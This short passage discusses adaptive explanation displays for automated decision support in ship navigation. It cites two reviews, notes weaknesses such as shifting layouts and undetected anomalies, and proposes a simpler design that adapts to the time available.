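If people do not know when they need an explanation, the system could decide for them. Research has been moving from displays that always show a lot towards ones that adapt to the person and the situation, according to *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, a review of 14 empirical papers by Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares propose a maritime version in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*. Their system would estimate the operator's state in real time, from signals that could include brain activity, and adjust what it explains and when.

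The direction of research is weak evidence that adaptive displays work, and the maritime version is still a proposal. It also has two likely weaknesses. A display that rearranges itself can leave the supervisor searching for a reading that has moved when time is short. The system also has to detect that a situation is unusual before it can add explanation, so it would help least with problems it had not detected. Porathe's handover display has the same limitation.

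A simpler form of adaptation would depend only on the time available. With 30 seconds left, the screen could show the planned action, the ship it is meant to avoid and a countdown. With ten minutes left, it could add the analysis and the input data in fixed places on the same chart. This fits the finding that reasoning improves navigators' understanding but takes longer to absorb, and the software would not have to infer what the navigator is thinking. However, it would need a reliable estimate of the time left, which it would get wrong if it had misjudged the danger.
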